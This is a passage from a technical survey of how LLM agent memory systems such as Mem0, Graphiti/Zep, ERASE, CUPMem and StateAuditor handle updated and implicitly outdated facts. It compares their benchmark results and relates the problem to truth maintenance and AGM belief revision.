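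The new version's searches also return far more text. According to Mem0's package page, a search in these tests could return up to 200 records. On LoCoMo, searches returned an average of 6,956 tokens per question, about a quarter of the conversation and four times the figure in the 2025 paper. The scores come from the company's paid service, which includes improvements that the open-source version lacks.

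Contradictions remain difficult for the new version. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to 10 million tokens, it scored 65.0 on updated facts but only 35.7 on resolving contradictions when tested with million-token histories. The store also keeps growing, and the migration guide advises developers who need to limit its size to set expiry dates or clean it up periodically, which still requires deciding what to delete.

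The new version also stores the agent's own statements with the same weight as the user's. If the agent says, "I've booked your flight for March 3", it can recall the booking later. On LongMemEval, the score for questions about what the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 98.2, the largest gain of any category. But if the booking failed and the agent didn't notice, no later step removes the false statement from the store.

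### LangMem and ERASE

Two other systems in *StaleBench* still let a model edit the store. LangMem, from the company LangChain, shows the model each new statement beside similar stored memories, and the model returns new memories and changes to existing ones in a single call. Deletion is off by default. ERASE, a research method by Li and colleagues, retrieves the five stored facts nearest to the new statement, and the model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. ERASE then always stores the new statement, which avoids the gap in Mem0's pseudocode. Murshed rebuilt ERASE from its paper and tested both systems on the same 150 facts, using Qwen2.5-14B to answer the questions in every case.

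| System and the model that edits the store | Current version first, by label | Current version first, by text | Correct answers | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| LangMem, GLM-4.6 | 0.800 | 0.147 | 0.613 | 0.413 |
| ERASE, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.853 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| ERASE, GLM-4.6 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.813 |

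With LangMem, GLM-4.6 made the answers worse. It merged statements into career histories, such as a list of all the teams a motorcycle racer had ridden for, with years. In 72% of cases, the first memory returned contained both the current value and an old one. A quarter of these top memories also included years after 2020, although the statements ended in that year, because GLM-4.6 had added facts from its training. Some of these facts were true, but a reader could not tell them apart from those in the statements.

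ERASE with GLM-4.6 gave the best results of any system in this trial. With Qwen2.5-14B, ERASE kept 1,395 facts, rewrote 88 and deleted 147, including some about people the new statement hadn't mentioned. For 20 of the 150 questions, the search results contained no version of the right fact, old or new. With GLM-4.6, ERASE deleted almost as many facts (135), but only two questions had search results with no version of the right fact. In Dana's store, the peanut allergy could easily be among the five facts nearest to the move to Oslo, because both concern Dana. A model that wrongly judged the allergy out of date would delete it.

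Short names caused the opposite problem. A new statement about "Ebrard" often didn't bring up the old one about "Marcelo Ebrard", so the model couldn't edit the old one.

### Several facts about one person

*StaleBench* hardly tests whether a system confuses two facts about the same person. Zhao, Pu and colleagues tested this in *TASK Memory* in November 2026. Their system stores each memory as text and adds small, removable changes inside the language model that control when the model uses that text. The system recognises which memory a new statement concerns by comparing the model's internal activity as it reads the statement with a stored pattern for each memory's subject.

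When the system relied on the subject match alone, it wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a set where many subjects had several facts.

In the full system, a language model also checks whether the new statement gives a new value for the same attribute or states a different fact. This reduces the problem, but the result depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the system still wrongly retired 34% of the memories in sets with many facts per subject. In a simpler test with 150 revised facts, Llama-3.1-8B made no mistakes, while Qwen3-8B retired nothing wrongly but missed 14% of the real updates. A designer who tests automatic updates on unrelated facts could therefore see none of the wrongly retired memories.

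In the simpler test, the system using Qwen3-8B answered 82.7% of the questions about revised facts correctly when it automatically retired old versions, compared with 34.0% when both versions stayed in the store. The models tested are small, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

### When plain retrieval is enough

This work on the write path is worthwhile only if it gives better or cheaper answers than searching the raw history. Bao and colleagues' timestamped chunks did at least as well as most purpose-built memories. In *StaleBench*, plain embedding search with dates shown came within about two points of ERASE's best score, which ERASE reached without dates and on a smaller set of facts.

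Zhao and colleagues compared raw text with extracted facts more directly. They took 128 LongMemEval questions about updated facts and users' statements, and used only the sessions that contained the answers. The reader model answered 109 questions correctly from the full text of those sessions and 99 from all the facts that a model had extracted from them. Extraction lost some of the answers but cut the prompt from 4,723 tokens to 533.

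They also ran Mem0 and other memory systems on LoCoMo. Qwen3-8B answered the questions and built Mem0's store, and a stronger model, GLM-5.3, judged the answers. One of the other systems, A-Mem, links related notes and revises old ones when new ones arrive.

| What the reader received | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 5 records | 19.5% | 257 |
| BM25 search over extracted facts, 5 records | 33.6% | 299 |
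| Mem0, 30 records | 30.4% | 1,226 |
| A-Mem, 30 records | 55.9% | 6,845 |
| Full conversation | 64.2% | 19,488 |

A simple keyword search over extracted facts beat Mem0 while using a quarter as many tokens. Because it searched facts instead of raw messages, this result doesn't show that raw history is better, but it does suggest that Mem0's processing added little here. Mem0 may do better with a stronger model than Qwen3-8B. Using the full conversation was again the most accurate option, but it took 65 times as many tokens as the keyword search.

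Building a memory store also takes time and tokens, which the price per question leaves out. For the 329 statements in *StaleBench*, ERASE needed half an hour of model time and LangMem about three hours, while plain search needed no language model. Jiang and colleagues measured six other memory systems, whose stores took between 1.3 and 7 million tokens to build. A-Mem's took 15 hours. Smaller models also made more formatting errors when they wrote to the store. In Nemori, 30% of the memory operations had such errors with a 3-billion-parameter model and 18% with GPT-4o-mini. The software could repair many of them, but a failed write can leave an unnoticed gap in the store.

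On LoCoMo, Mem0 used about 24,000 fewer tokens per question than supplying the full conversation. By a rough calculation, a store that took 1.3 million tokens to build would save that many after about 54 questions, if all tokens count equally. Compared with retrieving 15 raw chunks of 256 tokens each, Mem0 saves only about 2,100 tokens per question, so saving 1.3 million would take around 630 questions.

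## Graphiti: old facts kept and dated

Mem0 stopped overwriting records because overwriting destroyed details that the agent needed later. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, keeps the old fact and records when it stopped being true. Zep AI develops Graphiti and sells Zep, a hosted service built on it. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe the design in the paper *Zep*. Keeping old facts lets an agent answer questions about the past that it couldn't answer if those facts had been overwritten, but Graphiti's default search returns facts that are no longer true along with current ones.

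### Facts as links with two clocks

Graphiti stores an agent's memory as a graph whose nodes are entities, such as people, companies and places. Each fact is a link between two entities. For example, "Dana lives in Oslo" is a link between Dana and Oslo, with the sentence attached. Graphiti also keeps every original message as a raw episode and connects it to the facts drawn from it, so a program can trace any fact to its source.

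Each link has four dates:

- **valid_at**: when the fact became true.
- **invalid_at**: when it stopped being true.
- **created_at**: when Graphiti stored the link.
- **expired_at**: when Graphiti retired the link.

The first two track events in the world (valid time), and the other two track changes in the database (transaction time). The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls a record that tracks both "bi-temporal".

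The two clocks differ whenever news arrives late. Suppose Dana tells the agent on 10 January that her sister Marta works at a bank. Marta starts a new job at a hospital on 1 February, but Dana doesn't mention it until 1 May. The store then contains two links:

| Link | valid_at | invalid_at | created_at | expired_at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta works at the bank | 10 January | 1 February | 10 January | 1 May |
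| Marta works at the hospital | 1 February | none | 1 May | none |

To find what was true on a date $w$, a program looks for links with

$$\text{valid\_at} \le w < \text{invalid\_at}$$

To find what the agent believed on a date $s$, it looks for links with

$$\text{created\_at} \le s < \text{expired\_at}$$

A missing end date counts as infinitely late. The answers are:

- **Where does she work now?** At the hospital, because that link has no end date.
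- **Where did she work in March?** Also at the hospital, although the agent didn't know it in March.
- **What did we believe in April?** That she worked at the bank, because Graphiti retired that link only in May.

The April answer would explain why the agent sent Marta's birthday card to the bank. If Graphiti recorded only when events happened, the agent would seem to have known about the hospital in April. If it recorded only when facts were stored, it would give the bank as the answer for March.

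Graphiti edits the dates on an existing link, so its history is less complete than that of a full bi-temporal database, which would keep a separate version of the link for each change. Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs* gives the example of a user who reports buying a phone in July and then corrects the month to August. Graphiti replaces the July date on the link, so only the original message still shows what the agent first believed.

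### From a message to a retired link

Graphiti processes each message in several steps, most of which use a language model:

1. It stores the message as a raw episode, with the time it was sent.
2. The model reads the message and the four before it, and lists the entities. Graphiti searches for existing entities with similar names or summaries, and the model decides whether each one is new.
3. The model writes each fact as a link between two entities. It compares the link with existing ones between the same two entities, so that a repeated fact doesn't get a second link.
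4. The model works out the dates. If a message from 15 May says that Bob started at Acme a week ago, valid_at is 8 May.
5. Graphiti looks for similar links, and the model picks out any that the new fact contradicts. If the two overlap in time, Graphiti sets the old link's invalid_at to the new link's valid_at and fills in expired_at.

The last search must cover more of the graph than the search for repeated facts, because Marta's two jobs link her to different employers. As in Mem0, the result depends on whether a model detects that two statements conflict. A mistake can hide a true fact, but its link stays in the graph, so someone can restore it.

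Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Zep's engineers describe a user, Josh, who first mentions divorcing Jane last month and then mentions marrying her in 2005. Graphiti compares the dates of the two events and marks the marriage as no longer current, even though Josh mentioned it second. The same rule would keep Dana's Oslo address current if an old email with the Lisbon address arrived later.

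Rasmussen and colleagues, however, write that Graphiti "consistently prioritizes new information" by order of arrival. Under that rule, the old email would cause Graphiti to invalidate the correct address. In *StaleBench*, when facts arrived in random order, invalidating them by order of arrival did as badly as overwriting them, so keeping the old versions helps only if the system invalidates the right one.

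### Zep's own results

Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, with histories averaging about 115,000 tokens. They compared it with giving the reader the whole history.

| Reader and questions | Full history | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 60.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, updated facts | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all questions | 55.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, updated facts | 76.9% | 74.4% |

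Zep cut the prompt to about 1,600 tokens and, with GPT-4o, cut the response time from 28.9 to 2.6 seconds. But accuracy on questions about updated facts, where the four dates should help most, improved only with GPT-4o, the larger of the two models. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have trouble interpreting Zep's dates. Accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said fell with both models, from 94.6% to 80.4% with GPT-4o.

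All the authors worked for Zep AI, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also leaves out plain retrieval, which would have shortened the prompt too, so it is impossible to tell how much the graph or the dates contributed. On an older benchmark, Deep Memory Retrieval, Zep scored 94.8%, compared with 94.4% for putting the full conversation in the prompt. Rasmussen and colleagues call that benchmark inadequate because its conversations have only about 60 messages.

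### Retired links in the search results

Murshed tested the open-source version, Graphiti 0.29.2, on the same 150 changing facts as Mem0. Qwen2.5-14B made the decisions on the write path and answered the questions. Of the 329 statements, 179 replaced an earlier version of a fact, and Graphiti invalidated 157 links. The two counts don't prove that every invalidation was correct, but the write path was clearly working.

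The default search did not account for whether a link had been retired. It returned retired links alongside valid ones, and for 96 of the 150 questions it ranked a retired link above a valid one. Murshed then reordered the same search results to put the valid links first, which required no further model calls.

| Search | current@1 | Correct answers | current@1, short names | Correct answers, short names |
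|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti, as installed | 0.347 | 0.593 | 0.180 | 0.433 |
| Graphiti, valid links first | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.640 | 0.773 |
| Plain embedding search | 0.460 | 0.573 | 0.140 | 0.427 |

As installed, Graphiti put the current version first less often than plain search did, even though it had marked most of the old versions. Using those marks to put valid links first raised current@1 from 0.347 to 0.833 and the reader's accuracy from 0.593 to 0.893. A stronger model on the write path made almost no difference. With GLM-4.6, current@1 was still 0.347 as installed and rose to 0.860 with valid links first. Graphiti has a filter for valid links, but a developer has to switch it on.

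Short names caused a separate problem on the write path. Graphiti treated some of them as new people, so it created 538 entities instead of 445. It also made only 137 invalidations, and sorting the results can't correct outdated links that Graphiti never invalidated.

These figures may overstate the problem for customers of the hosted service. According to Zep's *Facts*, the text that Zep prepares for the reader includes each fact's dates. Murshed's reader saw no dates here, and in Murshed's other tests visible dates nearly eliminated the harm from old versions. *Beyond Static Graphs* also describes rewording a retired fact, for example from "works as a junior manager" to "used to work", which should help a reader even without dates.

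The search has changed too. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. Zep's *Searching the Graph* now describes a hosted search that recognises phrases about time in a question and limits the facts to that period. If confidence in the phrase is low, it searches across all periods.

Graphiti has also done badly on other tests, though those results are harder to interpret. On the longest FactConsolidation list, Zep answered 7% of the single-fact questions, compared with 48% for BM25. That list numbers its facts instead of dating them, which probably makes Zep's date extraction much less useful. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) describes 385 difficult cases of updating and forgetting. Graphiti handled 24% of those about time limits on facts, its best category, and 13% of those where the update used different wording. These scores are low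 partly because the cases depend on exact wording, which Graphiti loses when it rewrites messages as facts.

### Choosing the latest version by a fixed rule

When a new fact arrives, Graphiti has a model decide which fact is out of date. The two-step method of Reddy and Challaram, first released as *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, leaves conflicting facts in the store until someone asks a question. A model then lists the matching statements, and code picks the one with the highest version number.

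Reddy and Challaram's method applies the rule at every step of a question that combines several facts. To find where someone's spouse was born, it first identifies the current spouse and then searches for that person's birthplace. On the longest FactConsolidation list, the method correctly answered 27% of such questions with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with GPT-4o. None of the 22 systems in the benchmark's published comparison exceeded 7%, but those were general-purpose, while they built theirs around this task's rule.

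The fixed rule contributed little to the gain on single-fact questions. Averaged over four list lengths, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.2% when it answered directly, 76.0% when it listed the candidates and then chose one, and 78.0% when it listed them and code applied the rule. Reddy and Challaram have since retitled the paper to emphasise the listing step.

Poikarayil and colleagues point out that the comparison with direct answering changed the method of choosing, the prompt, the output format and the sampling settings at once. Comparing the model's choice with the code's is cleaner, since both used the same extraction prompt and sampling settings. When the model had listed at least two candidates, the code was right 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%. The code also always makes the same choice from the same list, which makes errors easier to trace.

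Taking the newest version works only for questions about the present. On LongMemEval, this rule failed on five questions that the direct method answered correctly. One was about the state before the current one, and another required combining facts over a period. The rule would also fail on "Where did Marta work before the hospital?", which can be answered using Graphiti's dates.

The latest statement can also be wrong. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes fixed rules that leave some conflicts undecided. Compared with always accepting the latest write, these rules reduced incorrect overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, though some of the reduction came from the undecided cases.

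A memory system can use fixed rules and still keep two timelines. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) cites MemStrata, which retires old facts by a fixed rule and records the change on both timelines.

### What keeping history costs

A history of facts depends on accurate dates, but people often leave dates out of their messages. When a message uses the present tense, Zep takes the time of the message as the start of the fact. Marta may have worked at the bank for ten years, but her link starts on 10 January, so a search for who employed her the previous December finds nothing. Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates* describes corrections to two other errors. The service had been dating some plans to the future and treating soft deadlines as the end of a fact. Zep warns in its documentation that the dates don't establish that a fact is true.

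*MoM* tests 140 cases in which two reports give different locations for the same object and nothing shows which is newer or more reliable. A memory system should keep both reports and tell the user about the conflict. Graphiti kept both valid in only 10.7% of the cases. After a later check resolved the conflict, Graphiti answered 39.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for a store of raw statements and 97.9% for MoM's own method, which records the conflict and then its resolution.

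The store also grows with every change. After Murshed's 329 statements, Graphiti held 321 links, of which only 164 were still active. A few hundred extra sentences take up almost no space, but maintaining the graph is slow. Graphiti made 3.9 model calls per statement and took 3.6 hours in total, or about 39 seconds per statement. ERASE, which edits or deletes old records, took about five seconds per statement.

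Keeping history is hardest to reconcile with requests to delete personal data. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a company to delete what it holds about them, and a retired link is still personal data. Zep can delete a user and all of that user's conversations in a single call. Removing one message is more complicated because its content is stored in several parts of the graph. According to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, a link remains if another message also supports it, and an entity's summary may still contain information from the deleted message.

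Deleting a message doesn't undo an invalidation either. If Dana deletes the message about moving to Oslo, and no other message mentions the move, the Oslo link disappears but the Lisbon link stays invalid. The graph then has no current city for Dana, much like the store in which Mem0 deleted Lisbon without adding Oslo.

Marta's case is even harder because she never used the agent and has no account to delete. Someone would have to find every message, link and summary in Dana's graph that mentions her. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* notes that Graphiti has no command for deleting everything that matches a query.

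## STALE: new facts that invalidate old ones without mentioning them

When Dana moves to Oslo, a memory system that retires the Lisbon record has corrected only one fact. Suppose the store also holds these records from Dana's years in Lisbon:

- Dana goes to the gym by the river on Tuesdays.
- Dana takes the tram to work, which takes 25 minutes.
- Dana's doctor is Dr Almeida.
- Dana is allergic to peanuts.

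Dana writes, "I've just moved to Oslo for a job at a museum." The records of Dana's gym and commute are now almost certainly out of date, the record of the doctor may be, and the allergy is unchanged. But the message doesn't contradict any of these records, so nothing prompts a system that looks for contradictions, as Graphiti and the 2025 version of Mem0 do, to change them. If Dana asks for help planning the week, the agent may still keep Tuesday evening free for the old gym, which is in another country.

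### Why a search can miss these records

Mem0 and Graphiti compare a new fact only with the stored records most similar to it. "Dana has moved to Oslo" is similar to "Dana lives in Lisbon", but it shares only Dana's name with the record about Dana's doctor, Dr Almeida, and hundreds of other records might share that too. Retrieval has the same weakness, because "Can you book me a check-up?" brings up the record about Dr Almeida but probably not the one about the move.

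Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, explain why a better reader can't make up for this. Suppose two stores are identical except that only one records the move. If a search returns the same records from both, without the move, the reader gets the same prompt and can't tell the stores apart. But Dr Almeida is a safe answer only for the store with no record of the move. To avoid a mistake, the agent has to check with Dana, which memory should make unnecessary.

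One test used an agent that publishes software packages and similar items. Each item had passed a check, but something it depended on had since failed. For example, a signing key had been revoked, and the notice named only the key, not the item. When the search returned nothing about the failure and the agent relied on its memory, it published 645 of 657 such items.

### How the benchmark works

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios, unrelated to *StaleBench*. Each scenario contains an old statement by a user and a later one that makes the first untrue without mentioning it. The paper calls this an implicit conflict.

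In half of the scenarios (Type I), both statements are about the same attribute. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half (Type II), a change in one attribute undermines another. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Dana's gym, commute and doctor are Type II cases.

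Chao and colleagues built the scenarios in four steps:

1. A language model takes one of 104 attributes, such as bedtime or commute, invents a person and writes the old statement.
2. Another model writes the new statement. Its instructions rule out open negation and any mention of the objects in the old statement.
3. The model from step 2 then reviews the pairs and rejects any that are implausible, don't conflict or make the conflict obvious. Human experts review and edit the rest.
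4. Models expand each statement into a chat session, and a program places the two sessions among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

Each scenario comes with three questions. For the cyclist, they would be:

- **Recognition** ("State Resolution"): does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise** ("Premise Resistance"): the user cycles every day, so what maintenance does the bike need?
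- **Application** ("Implicit Policy Adaptation"): the user asks for a commuting plan for the week.

Nine language models read the history directly. Five memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, stored the history and answered from what they had stored. The table shows selected results, with the Type I score before the Type II score in each cell.

| System | Recognition | False premise | Application | Overall |
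|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
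| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Most systems failed almost every question with a false premise. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but when the question assumed the old fact was still true, its answer relied on that fact in 70% of the same scenarios. Type II was harder than Type I for nearly every system.

Of the five existing memory systems, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini with the history in its prompt. Most of LightMem's wrong answers on the application questions came after it had retrieved the new statement. It retrieved that statement in 67.8% of cases and still answered wrongly in 78.6% of those. LightMem also rarely updated the old statement when it stored the new one. The three most similar records included the old statement in 60.5% of cases, but the model judged that only 3.3% of these old records needed an update.

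CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, searches more widely when a fact changes. It files every memory under a fixed list of areas of life. A model names the areas that a change could affect, so a change of address also brings up memories about commuting. The model then decides whether to keep, retire or replace each memory, or mark it as unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It costs about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem, and can only handle attributes that fit its list.

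The scores probably overstate how badly current systems do, since the models date from early 2026 or before. The expected conclusion is debatable in some Type II scenarios. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, which is supposed to show that the user has moved. The user could be on holiday, and a careful assistant might ask. Every scenario contains a real change, so the benchmark doesn't penalise a system that doubts facts that still hold.

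### A corrected memory and an unchanged answer

CUPMem recognised about 90% of the changes but applied them in fewer than half of the open requests. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) traces part of this gap to the usual way of checking an answer, listing its claims and comparing each with the evidence. For example, a weekly plan that keeps Tuesday evening free for "your usual workout" assumes that Dana lives in Lisbon without stating it. When GPT-5.5 checked answers this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of the recognition cases and all of the false-premise cases, but in only 38% of the open requests.

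Their system, StateAuditor, also checks in the other direction, from the changed facts to the answer:

1. A search collects dated statements from the history, and a model drafts an answer.
2. One check lists what the question and the draft assume about the user and labels each assumption valid, outdated or unknown.
3. Another check builds a timeline of the user's circumstances and tests whether the draft fits each current value, even if the draft doesn't mention it.
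4. A model proposes changes from an old value to a new one, with a quotation for each. Ordinary code confirms that both quotations exist and that the new one is later.
5. If the draft relies on an old value, a model rewrites it and adds a sentence about the change. If the value is unknown, the new answer ends with a question to the user.

Sun and He ran this on all 400 scenarios in STALE, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. An earlier version had the two checks but not step 4.

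| Version | Recognition | False premise | Application | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 61.5% / 29% | 21.5% / 12.5% | 63.5% / 49% | 39.5% |
| Earlier version | 79.5% / 67.5% | 74.5% / 57.5% | 72.5% / 60% | 68.6% |
| Full StateAuditor | 80% / 63% | 80.5% / 62% | 80.5% / 75.5% | 73.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the two checks. Step 4 added 5.0 points, mainly on the open requests, but lowered recognition of Type II changes. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

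The code in step 4 can't tell whether a new fact replaces an old one. It accepted all 290 planted pairs in which the quotations and dates were right but the old statement was still true. Skipping the code made no real difference to accuracy on a sample of 100 scenarios, because the model proposed few bad pairs.

The gains were also smaller on other tests. On HorizonBench, a benchmark about changing preferences, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 45.8%, but the control reached 41.7%, and the difference could be due to chance. On 120 harder scenarios written for the study, StateAuditor gave no gain. When nothing had changed, it still rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add a question that judges usually found unnecessary. Turning off these questions reduced the rewrites to 3% but also lowered the STALE score to 72.3%, which seems a good trade for an assistant used every day.

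StateAuditor corrects the answer but not the store, so it has to repeat the audit every time Dana asks a question. Each audit adds about five seconds.

### Truth maintenance and belief revision

AI researchers worked on a cleaner version of this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described the truth maintenance system, which runs alongside a reasoning program. Whenever the program draws a conclusion, it gives the system a justification, which is a record of the beliefs behind that conclusion. The system labels each belief "in" if there is a current reason to believe it and "out" if there isn't.

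A justification has two lists: beliefs $I$ that must be in, and beliefs $O$ that must be out. If $J(n)$ is the set of justifications for a belief $n$, then

$$n \text{ is in} \iff \text{for some } (I,O) \in J(n),\ \text{all of } I \text{ is in and all of } O \text{ is out}$$

Support can't run in a circle, so every chain of reasons has to start from something that needs no further reason, such as a message from Dana. For Dana's records, the justifications might look like this:

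| Belief | Justification | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana lives in Lisbon | Dana's old message is in, and "Dana has left Lisbon" is out | Out |
| 2. Dana goes to the gym by the river | 1 is in | Out |
| 3. Dana takes the tram to work | 1 is in | Out |
| 4. Dana needs a reminder at 17:30 on Tuesdays | 2 is in | Out |
| 5. Dana's doctor is Dr Almeida | 1 is in; or "Dr Almeida sees Dana by video" is in | In |
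| 6. Dana is allergic to peanuts | Dana's message about the allergy is in | In |

The move brings "Dana has left Lisbon" in, and belief 1 goes out. The system then follows the justifications to the gym and the tram, and from the gym to the reminder, which shares no words with the move. Belief 5, about the doctor, stays in because of the video appointments. Without them it would go out too, and the agent would have no reason to name a doctor. Dana might still have one, so the agent should ask.

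Philosophers and logicians approached the problem through rules for rational change. The best-known account is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences $K$ that includes everything that follows logically from them. Revising $K$ by a new sentence $p$ takes two steps:

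$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The operation $\div$ removes enough beliefs that $K$ no longer implies "not $p$". The operation $+$ then adds $p$ and its consequences. The result must be consistent (unless $p$ contradicts itself), and it should keep as many of the old beliefs as possible.

Minimal change alone would keep the belief that Dana goes to a gym in Lisbon, because it is logically compatible with Dana living in Oslo. The belief would be removed only if $K$ also contained a rule such as "people use a gym in the city where they live". The rule, the gym belief and the move can't all be true, so AGM needs a way to choose which belief to give up. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the least entrenched one, meaning the one least useful for explaining other things. General rules are usually more entrenched than single facts, so the gym belief would be removed.

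A related approach separates basic beliefs from those held only because they follow from other beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that a party will support a subsidy and that one of its members, Ms Smith, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the second only because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party is against it, Bob concludes that Smith will vote no, while Abe still expects a yes. A store of separate sentences has the same problem as Abe, because it doesn't record that one fact depends on another.

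Neither theory settles what should happen if Dana moves back to Lisbon. Doyle's system would restore belief 1 and, with it, the belief about the gym, even if Dana has cancelled the membership. Similarly, under AGM's most debated rule, recovery, someone who gives up a belief and later regains it also regains everything lost along with it.

### What free-text memories lack

A truth maintenance system receives its justifications from the program that did the reasoning, but people rarely state theirs in conversation. Dana never said, "I go to this gym because I live in Lisbon." To apply the example above to ordinary records, an agent would need to know what each record depends on, whether it fails without that support or only becomes less likely, and whether anything else supports it. It would also have to recognise that "I've just moved to Oslo" defeats belief 1.

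An agent could log which records were in the prompt when it wrote each of its own conclusions. According to *MemShift* (2026), such a log only approximates the true dependencies. A prompt may contain 15 records when the conclusion needed only two, and a change to any of the other 13 would cast doubt on the conclusion needlessly. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the reason for each claim along with its source and version. Neither practice helps with Dana's gym, because she stated that fact directly and its link to Lisbon is common sense.

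### Whether a model can supply the links

The evidence depends heavily on how plainly the conversation states the links. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PACMI*), human annotators supplied all the links, and the system only had to follow them. It answered 297 of 300 questions correctly. Without following the links, it still answered 289 correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. Each test store held only six older records, so the reader usually received the new fact anyway. Following links should matter more in a large store, but these stores were too small to test that.

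In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, users state the links in words, for instance in a pasted list of a package's components. The system, Tether, has a model record what each successful check depended on. Before the agent reads a stored result, code follows these links through the whole store and marks the result as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed. In the main test, the agent published 0.3% of the items with a failed dependency, compared with 62% for the same memory without links, and it made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checks everything.

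Wang and colleagues then moved the statement of the links into a different session from the check:

| When the user stated the links | Links recorded | Failing items published with Tether | Without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

Nearly all the remaining errors came from missing links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the recorded chain was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did worse even when the links and the check were in the same session. It published 30% of the items with a failed dependency, partly because it also failed to record some of the failures.

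Dana's case is harder still, because the model has to infer links that nobody stated. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes StateGraph, which tries to infer them. It collects pairs of records that might be connected and asks a model whether one would still hold if the other stopped being true and everything else stayed the same. If the answer is no, the link is strict, and the system invalidates the dependent record unless something else supports it. If the answer is unclear, the link is weak, and the system marks the record as uncertain.

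StateGraph's first step found only 62.5% of the true links, and the final set of links had an F1 score of 61.7%, which reflects both missed and false links. StateGraph still beat the alternatives at finding the records that a change should withdraw, scoring 79.5% against 64.3% for a new version of CUPMem and 49.8% for Mem0. The question about each pair helped mainly by preventing wrong withdrawals, whose rate rose from 5.2% to 19.0% without it.

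This test had only 50 cases, which the researchers wrote themselves, and they no longer know how many runs the scores combine. On STALE, StateGraph and CUPMem practically tied, at 52.0% and 51.7%. The same model both proposes and tests the links, so it can make the same mistake twice. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar propose-and-verify process and likewise does not guarantee that the model will find every dependency.

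Current models can therefore record stated links well, but they miss too many unstated ones for an agent to assume that an unlinked record is still valid. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests distinguishing between verified links, guesses and unknown dependencies. In Dana's store, the link from the reminder to the gym could count as verified, because the agent set the reminder for that purpose, while the link from the gym to Lisbon would be a guess. After the move, the agent could ask whether Dana still uses the gym and cancel the reminder if not.

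## Supersede: an agent that rewrites a short set of notes

If an agent keeps its memory short enough for the model to read in full every time, it doesn't have to search for the records that a change affects. When Dana moves to Oslo, the model sees the Lisbon gym beside the old address and can correct both in one edit. But short notes fill up, so the model has to decide what to leave out. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tests how well models keep such notes when facts change. Even GPT-5.4 answered fewer questions correctly from its notes than from the conversation itself.

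### MemGPT's working context

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, built an early system of this kind. They compared the context window to a computer's main memory, which is fast but small, and outside storage to its disk. MemGPT divides the context window into three parts:

- **Instructions**, which never change.
- **Working context**, a block of text with a fixed maximum size, for key facts about the user and the agent. The model edits it by calling a function.
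- **A queue** of recent messages, which starts with a summary of older ones.

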